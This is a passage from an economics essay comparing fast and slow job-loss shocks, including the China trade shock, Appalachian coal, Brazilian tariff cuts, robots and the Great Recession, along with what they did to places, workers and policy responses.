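The main counter-argument is that Americans died because opioids became cheap and plentiful, and that declining places would have suffered badly even without the China shock. Ruhm (2019), in *Drivers of the fatal drug epidemic*, examined drug deaths between 1999 and 2015. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The opioid crisis*, he used a wide set of economic measures, including exposure to trade, across 3,098 counties. Drug deaths rose more in counties whose economies did worse, but other differences between the counties accounted for most of that link. In his preferred estimates, economic decline explains less than a tenth of the increase in deaths, and he thinks the true share could be zero.

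The car-plant study also supports part of this argument. Even in the counties that kept their plants, opioid deaths rose from about 1 per 100,000 in 2001 to 12 roughly a decade later, so most of the epidemic would evidently have happened without any closures. The 112 counties in the study had only 2.7 percent of the country's working-age adults. If all of them had lost a plant and suffered the full effect, the national death rate would have risen by 0.23 per 100,000.

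This arithmetic can't explain the whole disagreement, because Ruhm also doubts that the local link is causal. Pierce and Schott have a good reply on earlier trends, since exposed counties diverged only after the policy changed. Deaths of despair rose throughout the period in counties with a lot of manufacturing, but Pierce and Schott adjust for that and mainly compare counties with different kinds of industry. Their reply on drug supply is weaker. The result hardly changes when they account for state opioid laws and expansions of public health insurance. When they control for everything that changed statewide from year to year, deaths still appear to rise, but the estimate becomes very imprecise.

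Job loss and drug supply may also have worked together. The prescription painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1996, and disability payments rose in the exposed counties after 2000. Pierce and Schott suggest that some people may have first received opioids from the doctors who handled their disability claims. If a death required both job loss and easy access to pills, removing either would have prevented it, so the shares of deaths attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100 percent. Ruhm is probably right that economic decline explains little of the national epidemic, but the timing of deaths in Pierce and Schott's counties and after the plant closures makes it likely that factory losses caused some deaths locally.

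### Votes

Votes also shifted in exposed places. According to Autor and colleagues, Republicans gained in American districts more exposed to Chinese imports over the first two decades of this century, often at the expense of moderate Democrats. Fox News, a conservative television network, also gained viewers there. Researchers including Colantone and Stanig in 2018 found a similar shift towards nationalist parties in the more exposed parts of Western Europe.

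These comparisons can't establish that Chinese imports decided a particular close election because, as with jobs, they miss any effect common to more and less exposed places. Suppose imports raise the Republican vote share in the exposed half of a hypothetical state by 2 points relative to the other half. If the other half is unaffected, the statewide share rises by 1 point, and a Republican who won with 50.4 percent would have lost with 49.4 percent without the imports. But if imports also lowered the Republican share by 1 point everywhere, perhaps because cheaper goods made voters more content, the statewide effect would be zero, and the same candidate would have won anyway.

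Even if the effect were known exactly, a candidate's mistake or the weather on polling day could equally have decided an election won by less than a point. District results don't show who changed their vote, either. It may have been laid-off workers, or neighbours who kept their jobs but disliked what was happening to the town. Autor and colleagues think the later arrival of immigrants and other new workers also mattered, so it is hard to say how much of the shift was a response to lost jobs.

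The reaction to the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 suggests that voters did not judge trade policy only by its economic results. The tariffs raised consumer prices and did not bring the promised factory jobs, yet people in the places they protected became more likely to support Donald Trump in 2020. In a 2019 poll, 37 percent of Republican voters agreed that tariffs hurt the United States more than China, but 80 percent still favoured them.

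## Places that recovered and workers who did not, 2010 to 2025

Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010. China supplied 23.4 percent of America's manufactured imports that year and 23.6 percent in 2018. The share from Vietnam, Bangladesh and other poorer countries nearby rose only from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, so production hadn't just moved from China to its neighbors. If regions still adjusted as Blanchard and Katz described, most of the damage to employment should have faded by about 2017. In a 2021 paper, Autor and colleagues found that the damage had lasted until at least 2019, the last year in their data.

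### Effects that outlasted the shock

By 2019, Chinese imports had lowered the share of working-age people with factory jobs by an estimated 1.54 percentage points, or 55 percent of the total decline since the start of the century. The resulting drop in the share with any job was 86 percent as large, so other employers had replaced only about one in seven of the lost factory jobs.

Both figures are midpoints between two sources that differ somewhat. Employers' records, which count jobs, show a fall of 1.59 points in factory employment and a fall in total employment 97 percent as large, which means other employers replaced almost none of the lost factory jobs. Household surveys, which count people, show a fall of 1.49 points in factory employment and a fall in total employment 74 percent as large, which means other employers replaced about a quarter. The totals from both sources, like the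 earlier national totals, are calculated on the assumption that places with no exposure felt no effect.

The damage also grew after imports levelled off. In the employers' records, the fall in factory employment was about 1.3 points by 2007, 1.7 by 2015 and 1.6 by 2019.

### Graduates and narrow specialization

Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the 5 percent of commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age people in the Hickory area had a factory job and 16 percent had a degree, compared with 17 percent and 34 percent around Raleigh. Autor and colleagues suspected that differences like these explain why some places recovered and others did not. Employers in growing industries look for graduates, so places with few graduates may struggle to attract them. Where one industry dominates, its suppliers and skilled workers may leave once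 it starts to shrink, which gives the remaining firms less reason to stay.

To test the first explanation, they split the commuting zones by their share of graduates. In places with few graduates, each percentage point of market share that China gained in local industries lowered factory employment by 1.74 points and total employment by 2.47 points, so other employers were cutting jobs too. Yet the working-age population did not shrink. In places with many graduates, factories also cut jobs, but the employment rate eventually rose and the effect on income per person had disappeared by 2016.

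That higher employment rate came more from people leaving than from new jobs. For each point of market share that China gained, the working-age population of the places with many graduates ended up about 9 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. That estimate is hard to take literally, because it implies that Raleigh's population ended up smaller by about a quarter. The contrast between the two groups of places is more believable than the exact size of the effect.

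The evidence on specialization is weaker. Autor and colleagues measured it by squaring each industry's share of local jobs and adding the results. A place with ten equal industries scores 0.10, while one with 40 percent of its jobs in furniture and the rest spread evenly across six other industries scores 0.22. Losses were concentrated in the more specialized places, but for most outcomes and years the difference between more and less specialized places could be due to chance, and the researchers call this conclusion tentative. A similar process seems to have followed trade reform in Brazil. State labour laws don't seem to have mattered much, since places with lower minimum wages or weaker unions fared no better.

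### More jobs and a lower employment rate

Most research on the China shock had compared snapshots of a place, such as how many people in Hickory had jobs in 2000 and in 2019. Snapshots can't show whether these were the same people. *Places versus People*, by Autor and colleagues, uses records that follow individuals. Employers report each worker's pay to state unemployment insurance offices every quarter, and the Census Bureau uses a code for each person to link these reports to census answers and tax returns. The linked records show where people aged 18 to 64 worked, in which industry and for roughly what pay, in 43 states from 2000 to 2019.

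The researchers first counted the jobs in each place. The table shows a commuting zone that had 100,000 working-age people in 2000 and exposure one standard deviation above average.

| Compared with a place of average exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −800 | −1,400 |
| Other jobs | +500 | +3,500 |
| All jobs | −300 | +2,100 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 points | −1.0 points (could be zero) |

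Factory jobs never came back, and by 2019 about one in seven had been lost. But after 2010 other employers hired so quickly that exposed places ended up with more jobs than places that were less exposed. Most earlier studies ended around 2007, before the rebound. The 2021 paper continued to 2019 but mainly reported jobs as a share of the current population, which can fall even when the number of jobs rises. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels.

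Jobs in a town can increase while its employment rate falls, as a hypothetical example shows. The town has 10,000 working-age adults, 7,000 of whom work, and its factory cuts 500 jobs. Of the people who held those jobs, 200 turn 65 and retire, 200 find work in shops and care homes, and 100 stop working. Over the same years, employers outside the factory add 800 jobs. Former factory workers take 200 of them, and the other 600 go to newcomers, some of them immigrants and some young people in their first job. Another 200 working-age newcomers don't have jobs.

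| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 7,000 | 7,300 |
| Working-age adults | 10,000 | 10,600 |
| Employment rate | 70.0 percent | 68.9 percent |
| Original residents with jobs | 7,000 | 6,700 |

The town has gained 300 jobs, but 300 fewer of its original residents are working. Suppose the factory paid $50,000 a year and the service jobs pay $35,000. The 300 former factory workers still under 65 together used to earn $15 million a year and now earn $7 million.

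The adjustment lag therefore depends on the measure. In the exposed places, the number of jobs recovered in a little over ten years. The employment rate was probably still low after nineteen years, but the estimate for that point in *Places versus People* is too imprecise to rule out a full recovery. The 2021 paper, which uses different data, finds a clearer gap.

### Who took the new jobs

Autor and colleagues then counted the flows of people that changed the number of jobs. A worker can start or stop working, switch between a factory and another employer, move to or from another commuting zone, or enter or leave the 18-to-64 age group. Together these flows account for the whole change. The next table breaks down the gain of roughly 2,100 jobs. The figure for workers reaching 65 is what remains after subtracting the others from the total.

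| Change by 2019, compared with a place of average exposure | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|
| Fewer workers arrived from jobs in other places | −580 |
| Fewer workers left for jobs in other places | +290 |
| More people stopped working | −420 |
| More adults who had no recorded job in 2000 were working | +1,040 |
| More people who were under 18 in 2000 were working | +1,680 |
| Fewer workers reached 65 | +100 |
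| Total | +2,110 |

Switches from factories to other local employers leave the total unchanged, so they don't appear. They were also surprisingly rare. On net, about 200 people moved this way, equal to 14 percent of the lost factory jobs and only 6 percent of the new jobs elsewhere.

Most of the recovery came from people who had been children in 2000 and from adults taking their first recorded American job. In the records, someone who becomes self-employed or leaves the country looks the same as someone who stops working. Many of the people outside manufacturing who seem to have stopped working were probably immigrants who went home.

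This generational adjustment also explains much of the decline in factory jobs. More than half of the long-run loss came from young people not taking factory jobs that they would have taken in less exposed places. A factory that stops hiring shrinks as its workers retire, even if it never lays anyone off. So not every lost job in the earlier estimates meant a displaced worker, although many did, especially in the first years.

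The newcomers differed from the people who had worked in the factories. Women filled almost three-quarters of the net new jobs, and graduates filled more than 95 percent. Employment grew mainly among Hispanic people born in the United States and among immigrants, many of them Asian. It fell among white and Black Americans without degrees. Black workers held only 9 percent of factory jobs in 2000, but employment fell nearly as much among Black workers without degrees as among the far larger group of white workers without degrees.

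The new jobs also paid less. In 2000, 84 percent of factory workers were in industries that paid above the average for comparable workers, compared with 39 percent of other workers. All of the net job growth in exposed places was in industries that paid below that average.

Places that sold less to the rest of the country still employed many more nurses, teachers and waiters, and the reason isn't obvious. Autor and colleagues suggest that retired factory workers brought in money through Social Security pensions and Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. That money would have paid for health care, which drew in younger workers, whose children needed schools. The numbers of children and older people both grew, which fits this explanation, but the researchers haven't tested it.

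Trade may not even have caused the extra population. *Places versus People* finds that the working-age population of the more exposed place grew by about 5 percent relative to others, or 3 percent after adjusting for earlier growth. The 2021 paper finds no growth and some signs of a decline. *Places versus People* adjusts for fewer local characteristics and leaves out San Jose, whose technology industry makes it unusual. If exposed places in the South were going to attract families anyway, they would have added teachers and nurses without the China shock.

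Autor and colleagues report that the number of people aged 18 to 24 in exposed places fell for five or six years and then rose steeply, which doesn't look like the continuation of an old trend. They also report that exposed places had no more children in 2000 than other places did. But a count of children doesn't show whether the Hispanic populations of exposed places, which supplied many of the new workers, were already set to grow faster. The records show fairly directly that former factory workers took few of the new jobs, but it is less certain how many of those jobs existed because of the trade shock.

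### What became of the factory workers

Autor and colleagues also followed everyone who had worked in a factory in 2000, leaving people out once they passed 64. Here the comparison is between workers in a place one standard deviation more exposed than average and workers in an average one. For every 100 such workers, about one fewer had a job in 2010. By 2019 most of that gap had closed, but their jobs had changed:

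| Where they worked in 2019 | Difference per 100 workers |
|---|---|
| In a factory in the same place | −1.2 |
| For any employer in another place | −1.6 |
| Outside manufacturing in the same place | +2.5 |

These differences are small partly because they average over all factory workers, including those whose industry never competed with China. Factory workers in less exposed places were also leaving manufacturing, and the table shows only the additional effect of exposure.

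The lasting harm was to workers' pay. The researchers divided jobs into three equal groups by earnings in 2000. In the exposed places, factory workers who started in the lowest-paid group became less likely to reach the highest. Those in the middle group became less likely to move up and more likely to fall to the bottom. Even those who kept a factory job in the same place missed out on pay rises. The best-paid lost work in the first decade but had nearly caught up by 2019. The Social Security records up to 2007 show the same divide between high-paid and low-paid workers.

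Autor and colleagues conclude that these workers mostly stayed in the labour market and aged in place, without fully recovering their earnings. *Places versus People* reports movements between pay groups instead of dollars, so it doesn't show how large the remaining loss was. It does show why a recovery in employment is a poor guide to that loss, since a former machinist who now stocks shelves counts as fully employed.

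### Why so few people moved

Workers in these places became less likely to leave, contrary to the standard account of regional adjustment, in which workers leave places that lose jobs. Within two years of the shock, the number who had left for jobs elsewhere was lower by 400 to 600 for every 100,000 working-age people, and it was still lower by 290 in 2019. Arrivals fell by even more, so migration did reduce employment in these places, but not because more residents left for jobs elsewhere.

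Housing may be one reason people stayed. A family that owes $120,000 on a $140,000 house would have $20,000 left after selling. If the house's value falls by the 5.4 percent that Feler and Senses found, the family loses $7,560, more than a third of that money. The cities with the most jobs are often expensive, partly because they restrict building. Renters would face high rents there too, and falling rents at home give them another reason to stay. But departures fell within two years, probably too soon for house prices to have been the main cause at first.

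Lack of money may have mattered more directly, since people have to pay for a move before they earn anything from it. Departures fell most among the lowest-paid third of workers, who were least likely to have savings. Family ties may also have kept people from moving. Factory regions have an unusually large share of residents who were born in the state where they live, and people who have never left may rely on relatives for child care or help with an elderly parent. A higher wage in Houston would have to cover the cost of replacing that help.

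Age makes all of these obstacles worse. A move that costs $30,000 and raises a worker's pay by $4,000 a year takes seven and a half years to pay off, so it is easily worthwhile at 30 but not at 60. In the 2021 paper, people aged 25 to 39 were the only US-born group that left on net, which fits this reasoning.

Moving also helps only if there is a better job in the new place. A furniture worker's skills are worth most in another furniture town, and Chinese imports were hurting those towns too. If people had usually moved between factory towns, departures and arrivals would both fall in all of them, which is what the records show. Autor and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with their results but can't confirm it because they don't know where the missing arrivals would have come from.

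None of these barriers held everyone back. Departures fell among white workers but rose among Black, Hispanic and Asian workers taken together, and graduates moved both in and out more. A general fall in house prices can't easily explain that difference. Family ties, age and specialized skills could explain it if white workers without degrees tended to have stronger family ties, be older or have more specialized skills, but nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

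### Whether help shortened the lag

Public benefits replaced only a small part of the income lost in places that workers couldn't easily leave. The 2021 paper compares a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. By 2019, income per person, including benefits, had grown by 1.76 percent less in the more exposed place, while benefits per person had grown by 2.66 percent more. (The printed figure for benefits is 1.81 percent, but the paper's own estimate gives 2.66.) If benefits make up 15 percent of local income, the extra benefits added 0.4 percent to it. Without them, the income gap would have been about 2.2 percent, so they replaced less than a fifth of the loss.

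Most of the additional money came through Social Security and Medicare. Workers generally qualify for these by retiring or by being medically unable to work, so the money made it easier for them to stop working but did little to help them find new jobs. Spending on programmes for poor households hardly changed.

Trade Adjustment Assistance was meant to help workers who had lost their jobs to imports by offering free training and longer unemployment benefits. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes its poor record. Congress created the programme in 1962, but officials approved no applications until 1969. They approved 81 percent in 1980 and less than 15 percent in each of the next two years, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Until 2009 the programme excluded service workers, so waiters and shop staff who lost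 their jobs when factory pay disappeared could not apply. Congress let it lapse in 2022.

From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Leibenluft compares this with a high estimate of as many as 2 million jobs lost to Chinese imports in the early to mid-2000s. The 2013 study's figure of 982,000 factory jobs lost from 2000 to 2007 comes to about 140,000 a year, close to the number of workers covered. But the programme also served people who had lost jobs to imports from other countries, and its spending barely rose in the places most exposed to China.

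Researchers disagree about whether the training worked. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), an evaluation for the Labor Department, compared participants with other unemployed workers. After four years the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings but had not made up for the pay they missed while training. The evaluation estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. The four years included the Great Recession, when even a good course might not have led to a job.

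The comparison was also difficult because people who sign up for two years of training may have worse prospects than those who don't. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) addressed this problem by using differences among the Labor Department investigators who decided whether imports had caused each layoff. Some investigators approved many more cases than others in the same industry, and cases were assigned to them almost at random. Workers with lenient investigators should therefore have resembled workers with strict ones, except that more of those with lenient investigators got help.

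According to Leibenluft's summary, Hyman found that workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in pay during the course but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. They were more likely to change industry and to move to places with better jobs, so the programme seems to have reduced some of the barriers to moving. The gains faded with time only in states where training was short. Timing may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier evaluation, since a four-year study includes all of the lost pay but only some of the later gains. Hyman's estimate is more convincing, but it mainly describes borderline cases, in which the choice of investigator could change the outcome.

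Wage insurance encourages displaced workers to return to work by replacing part of their lost pay when they take a lower-paid job, whereas training delays their return. If a worker loses a job that paid $40,000 a year and can find only one that pays $30,000, insurance that covers half the gap pays $5,000 a year for a limited time. This makes it easier to accept the new job instead of waiting for a better one. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered workers aged 50 and over a version of this worth up to $10,000.

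*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses the programme's age limit to compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after becoming eligible. Those who qualified were more likely to be working during the first two years and earned about $18,000 more over four years, mostly because they spent less time without work. The programme also paid for itself because participants paid more tax and claimed fewer other benefits, as the researchers explain in *Wage Insurance* (2024), a shorter account for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

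This is good evidence that help can shorten the lag for a person, but weaker evidence that the same help would shorten it for a town. Wage insurance encourages people to take existing jobs, and in a place with few openings, a worker who finds one sooner may leave somebody else waiting longer. The studies compare individuals, so they would miss this effect.

Even less money went to the places themselves. Congress set up a fund of loans and grants for counties that lost jobs because of the North American Free Trade Agreement, but the fund received less than $45 million in total and took more than three years to start paying out. A broader programme for communities hurt by trade began in 2009, when the surge in Chinese imports was almost over, and Congress had repealed it by 2012.

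## Fast and slow shocks compared

The China shock was fast, but it was also permanent, concentrated in certain towns and hardest on workers without degrees. Any of these could explain why the damage lasted, so we can't tell from the China shock alone whether the same job losses would have done less harm at a slower pace. Comparing it with other episodes helps, because some took two years and others took thirty.

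### Coal after 1980

High oil prices set off a boom in American coal mining in the 1970s. By the early 1980s, oil prices were falling, new mines had opened in the West, and machines were replacing miners. Autor and colleagues report that coal employment fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 151,200 in 1990 and 80,400 in 2000. The industry lost 70 percent of its jobs in 21 years, but the lost jobs were only about 0.2 percent of all U.S. jobs.

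*The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust* (Black, McKinnish and Sanders, 2004) studies 32 counties in Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia that drew at least a tenth of their earnings from coal in 1969. It compares them with 139 counties in the same states that had similar populations but no coal. The comparison seems fair because employment grew at about the same rate in both groups from 1978 to 1982, when coal prices were steady.

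From 1983 to 1989, mining employment in the coal counties fell by 7.8 percent a year, and their total employment grew 2.7 percentage points a year more slowly than in the other counties. Over seven years, those rates eliminate about two-fifths of the mining jobs and leave the counties with 17 percent fewer total jobs than they would otherwise have had. In the invented country, the job shortfall in the hard-hit places peaked at 16 percent. The national economy grew throughout those years, so a recession can't explain the coal counties' losses.

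For every 10 mining jobs lost, another 3.5 disappeared in construction, shops and services. Black and colleagues call these spillovers modest, but their main estimate uses changes from one year to the next. When they measured changes over five years, the loss rose to 11 jobs, so most of the damage to local businesses seems to have come later. Among men aged 25 to 55, pay in coal areas also fell during the 1980s relative to areas without coal, by 9.7 percent in mining and 9.3 percent in other work. The number of poor families rose even though many people left.

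Autor and colleagues traced the effects much further, using commuting zones across the country. By 2006, 26 years after the decline began, the employment rate in a place hit harder than 95 percent of others had fallen 0.32 points further than in a typical place. They found no clear loss of population for the first two decades. The apparent conflict with Black and colleagues may arise because a miner could move to the next county without leaving the commuting zone.

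Coal declined slowly at the national level, but the places that depended on it still did badly. The industry lost about 5 percent of its jobs a year in the 1980s and 6 percent a year in the 1990s, a decline that lasted longer than the China shock. Local losses could be much faster relative to total employment. If mining supplies a quarter of a county's jobs and shrinks by 7.8 percent a year, the county loses about 2 percent of all its jobs every year. That would use up the invented country's entire refill rate, even before counting jobs lost when local shops close.

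### Brazil's tariff cuts

Brazil protected its industries with high import tariffs until 1990, then cut the average tariff from 30.5 to 12.8 percent in five years. Most of the cuts were in place by 1993, according to *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics* (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2014). Clothing and rubber lost more than 30 points of protection, while farming lost almost none. The industries with the highest tariffs got the biggest cuts, and the pattern of tariffs dated from 1957, so the government had little room to spare industries that were struggling in 1990.

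The harm to regions kept growing long after the cuts ended. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*, found that the effect on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10. They measured earnings in formal jobs, which are registered with the government and carry legal protections. By 2010, formal earnings in a region with a 10-point larger tariff cut had fallen 15.9 percent further behind. (Ten points is roughly the gap between a heavily exposed region and a lightly exposed one.)

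Their explanation is that capital moves slowly. A firm in a declining region keeps using its existing machines, but when they wear out, it buys replacements for a plant elsewhere. The remaining workers then produce less, so employers want fewer of them, and as firms leave, the region becomes less attractive to the rest. The results hold after adjusting for Brazil's currency falls of 1999 and 2002, its privatizations and the boom in commodity prices, so these later events don't account for the pattern.

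In the invented country, the gap starts to close once the losses stop, but in Brazil the gap between regions widened for more than a decade after the short shock ended.

A companion paper, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak's *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade* (2017), followed 585,078 people aged 25 to 44 who worked in farming, mining or manufacturing in December 1989. Over the next 21 years, those in a region with a 10-point larger tariff cut spent 9.9 fewer months in formal work, against an average of 125 months, and lost formal pay worth 1.8 years of their earlier earnings. They were no more likely to move away, and people who had worked in services did about as badly.

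The estimate of 1.8 years' lost pay is probably too high, because the records leave out informal work. In 2000 the harder-hit regions had more people without a job than other regions did. By 2010 that difference had disappeared, entirely because more people were working informally. Informal jobs replaced some of the lost income, but they lack the usual legal protections.

### The Great Recession

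The United States lost about 6 percent of its jobs in roughly two years from the start of 2008, much faster than it lost jobs to China or than Appalachia lost its mines. In *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, Yagan (2019) used administrative records to follow people from areas where the recession was more and less severe. Working-age people were over 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015 for each extra percentage point that unemployment rose in their area between 2007 and 2009.

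Most of these people had apparently stopped looking for work. Yagan thinks the most likely reasons are that their general skills declined while they were out of work, or that local employers were still hiring too little. Both explanations fit the data better than a loss of firm-specific skills or a fall in migration. Scaled up to the whole country, the estimate accounts for more than half of the age-adjusted fall in the employment rate between 2007 and 2015. This calculation, like the China job totals, relies on the assumption that a difference between places can stand in for a national effect.

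Places recovered better from the recession than from the decline of coal or competition from Chinese imports. Autor and colleagues estimate that average exposure to the recession lowered a place's employment rate by about 3.5 percentage points in 2009 but by less than 1.2 points in 2016. The gap then widened to 1.7 points in 2019, partly because people were moving in faster than jobs were appearing. Many of these places had been growing unusually quickly before the crash, probably because of the housing boom, so their 2006 employment rates may have been too high to last.

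Places exposed to the fastest of these shocks fared better than places exposed to slower ones. The obvious reason is that much of the work that stops in a recession later resumes, whereas a closed mine usually stays closed.

### Robots and routine work

New machines usually spread more slowly than a recession. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared American commuting zones by how many industrial robots their industries adopted between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers, about what the country added over the period, lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. These estimates account for some of the benefits that robots bring to other places through trade. Exposure was highest in places that made cars. The effects attributed to automation are unlikely to be just those of the China shock, since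 Autor and colleagues report that exposure to automation and exposure to Chinese imports are barely correlated across places.

Germany's experience suggests that the pace of robot adoption does not by itself determine how much it harms workers. Germany went from about 2 robots per thousand workers in 1994 to almost 8 in 2014, when the United States still had fewer than 2. Yet Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that new service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs. Incumbent workers in exposed industries became more likely to stay with their employer, often doing different work. Factories adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, and more young people went to university.

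A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone only if it has time. Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers and 3 percent of them retire or quit each year. If it doesn't replace them, it will have 737 after ten years. If it has to get down to 737 in two years, only 59 people will have retired or quit, and it must dismiss the other 204. The factory loses the same number of jobs either way, but the slow decline displaces nobody. This seems to me the clearest way speed could matter to incumbent workers, though a slower decline doesn't help the young people who would have had those jobs.

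Time was probably not the only thing that helped in Germany. Its unions are stronger than America's, and its factories were selling more abroad.

A similar sorting took place among Americans in routine jobs, such as operating machines and processing paperwork, which follow set procedures that can often be automated. Using a survey that has followed the same families for decades, Cortes (2016) found in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* that the most able routine workers tended to move up into professional and managerial jobs, while the least able tended to move into manual service jobs. Those who stayed in routine work had slower wage growth than people who stayed in other occupations. The gradual decline gave workers time to move, but those with the most to offer other employers benefited most.

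### Declining occupations in Sweden

The best evidence on what slow decline costs individuals comes from Sweden. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023) compared people whose occupations later declined with similar people whose occupations didn't. They counted an occupation as declining if it lost more than about a quarter of its jobs over three decades. Between 1986 and 2013, people who started in a declining occupation earned 2 to 5 percent less in total than they otherwise would have. The lowest-paid people in each declining occupation lost 8 to 11 percent.

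Sweden's slow decline cost workers about as large a share of their pay as the China shock did, once the losses are put in the same units. The China studies report losses in different units from the small Swedish percentages. In the Social Security records, the more exposed factory worker lost 46 percent of one year's pay, which is about 3 percent of pay over the sixteen years. The lowest-paid third lost about 8 percent of pay over the same period.

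The two comparisons differ somewhat. The American one is between factory workers who were more and less exposed to Chinese competition, most of whom faced some, and it measures losses against starting pay. Sweden also had generous unemployment benefits and retraining. Still, the Swedish percentages aren't enough to show that slower change protects workers, because the China shock also looks mild by the same measure.

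### The episodes side by side

The table puts losses over many years as a share of total pay where the studies allow it.

| Episode | Jobs lost | Years taken | Where | State of the economy | Loss per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Recession, US | 6 percent of all jobs | 2 | Nationwide, but uneven | Deep recession | Over 0.3 points less likely to work in 2015, per extra point of local unemployment |
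| Tariff cuts, Brazil | No national estimate | 5 | Regions with protected industries | Recession and very high inflation at first | About 9 percent of formal pay over 21 years |
| China shock, US | About 6 percent of factory jobs, including suppliers | 12 (1999 to 2011) | Factory towns, mostly in the South and Midwest | Two recessions | About 3 percent of pay over 16 years (8 percent for the lowest-paid third) |
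| Robots, US | 0.2 points off the employment rate | 17 | Mostly car-making areas | Mostly growth | Average wages 0.42 percent lower |
| Robots, Germany | Factory losses offset by services | 20 | Mostly car-making areas | Rising exports | Incumbents mostly kept their jobs |
| Coal, US | 70 percent of coal jobs | 21 | A small number of mining areas | Recessions, then long growth | Men's pay in coal areas 9 to 10 percent lower by 1990 |
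| Declining occupations, Sweden | Over a quarter in each | About 30 | Nationwide | Deep slump in the early 1990s | 2 to 5 percent of pay over 28 years (8 to 11 percent for the lowest-paid) |
| Routine jobs, US | A falling share of all jobs | About 30 | Nationwide | Mixed | Slower wage growth for those who stayed |

The losses do not shrink from the top of the table to the bottom, as they should if speed alone did the harm. The last column also mixes several kinds of loss. The figures for coal and American robots are for average wages in a place or a country, which include the wages of people who never lost a job. The Brazilian figure compares regions near the two extremes of exposure, while the figure for the China shock in the United States compares workers nearer the middle, so some of the difference between 9 and 3 percent comes from the choice of comparison.

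The effect of speed is also hard to separate from the other differences between these shocks. Coal, Brazilian industry and the factories that competed with China were all concentrated in particular places, and their losses were mostly permanent. Workers' education varied too. In 1970, 68 percent of coal miners in the four Appalachian states had not finished high school, compared with 37 percent of all workers there. Those miners might have struggled to find similar pay even if the mines had closed gradually.

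The same shock can also affect countries differently. In *Places versus People*, Autor and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese imports eliminated fewer factory jobs in Germany and Switzerland than in the United States and Britain, because German and Swiss firms also sold much more to China. In Japan, places whose industries faced many new Chinese imports even gained jobs because of cheap parts and growing exports.

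### Pairs that come closest to isolating speed

A good test would compare fast and slow job losses of the same kind, among similar workers in the same country. Nobody has run that test, but a few pairs of shocks come close.

Appalachian coal had a second bust between 2011 and 2016, when natural gas became cheap and over half of the region's mines closed, according to *The Local Economic Impact of Coal Mine Closures* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. It estimates a job-loss multiplier of 2.0, which means that about one other local job was lost for each mining job. That one additional job is nearly three times the 0.35 that Black and colleagues found for the 1980s, but close to their five-year figure of 1.1. The two busts may therefore have been more alike than the headline numbers suggest. The paper attributes its higher multiplier to a rise in miners'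 pay relative to other local wages, not to the pace of the closures.

In *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Demand Shocks for Coal Country*, Kraynak (2025) estimates that the later decline cost residents about $0.85 billion, as the value of coal produced fell by $8.03 billion between 2007 and 2017. That is a surprisingly small loss of about 11 cents for each dollar of lost production. The estimate relies on a model of how people choose where to live, and Kraynak gives no comparable figure for the 1980s, so we can't tell from it which bust cost residents more.

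The China shock had a slower phase in the 1990s and a faster one after 2000. American imports from China grew about 2.7 times as fast in the second phase, and the workers in the Social Security records lost about 2.6 times as much income per year. The losses rose roughly in line with import growth, with no sign that the faster pace added to them. But these estimates leave out any fall in pay that spread to everyone with a factory worker's skills, which is the kind of harm that speed should cause.

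The strongest evidence for a speed effect comes from Davis and von Wachter's work on mass layoffs. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their earlier pay over the following decades, compared with 2.8 years for men laid off when it was above 8 percent. Both groups had held steady jobs at larger firms in the same country, and the big difference was how many other people were looking for work. Some of the gap could still reflect which firms cut staff in a recession, but the differences between firms would have to be very large to double the loss.

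This evidence is about crowded labour markets, whatever the cause of the crowding. A single industry that sheds jobs quickly will have the same effect only if it is large relative to local employment. Mining was that large in the 32 coal counties, but the telephone exchanges of the 1920s and 1930s mostly were not.

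## Models of how fast is too fast, 2020 to 2026

Past shocks differ in more than speed, but economists can use models to isolate its effect. Four recent models bear on how fast is too fast. They differ mainly in what keeps displaced workers from moving to other work: unsuitable skills, a lack of savings, people's general slowness to change occupations, or a queue for retraining.

### When the new jobs need different skills

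Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared the arrival of electricity and assembly lines in American factories after 1900 with the arrival of information technology after 1980. For each occupation, they measured how much its workers stood to gain from the new technology. In 1900, the workers with the most to gain were mainly in factory trades, such as machinists and toolmakers, and in 1980 they included managers, scientists and instructors. The study used census data on men to follow jobs and pay for about forty years. In the table, a "favoured" occupation is one standard deviation above average on this measure of potential gain.

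| | Factory technology, 1900 to 1940 | Information technology, 1980 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra job growth in a favoured occupation | About 21 percent | About 13 percent |
| When the extra jobs appeared | By 1920 | After 2000 |
| Relative pay | Changed little | Rose quickly by 1990, then fell back |
| Employment response of men under 30, compared with older men | 21 percent larger | 124 percent larger |

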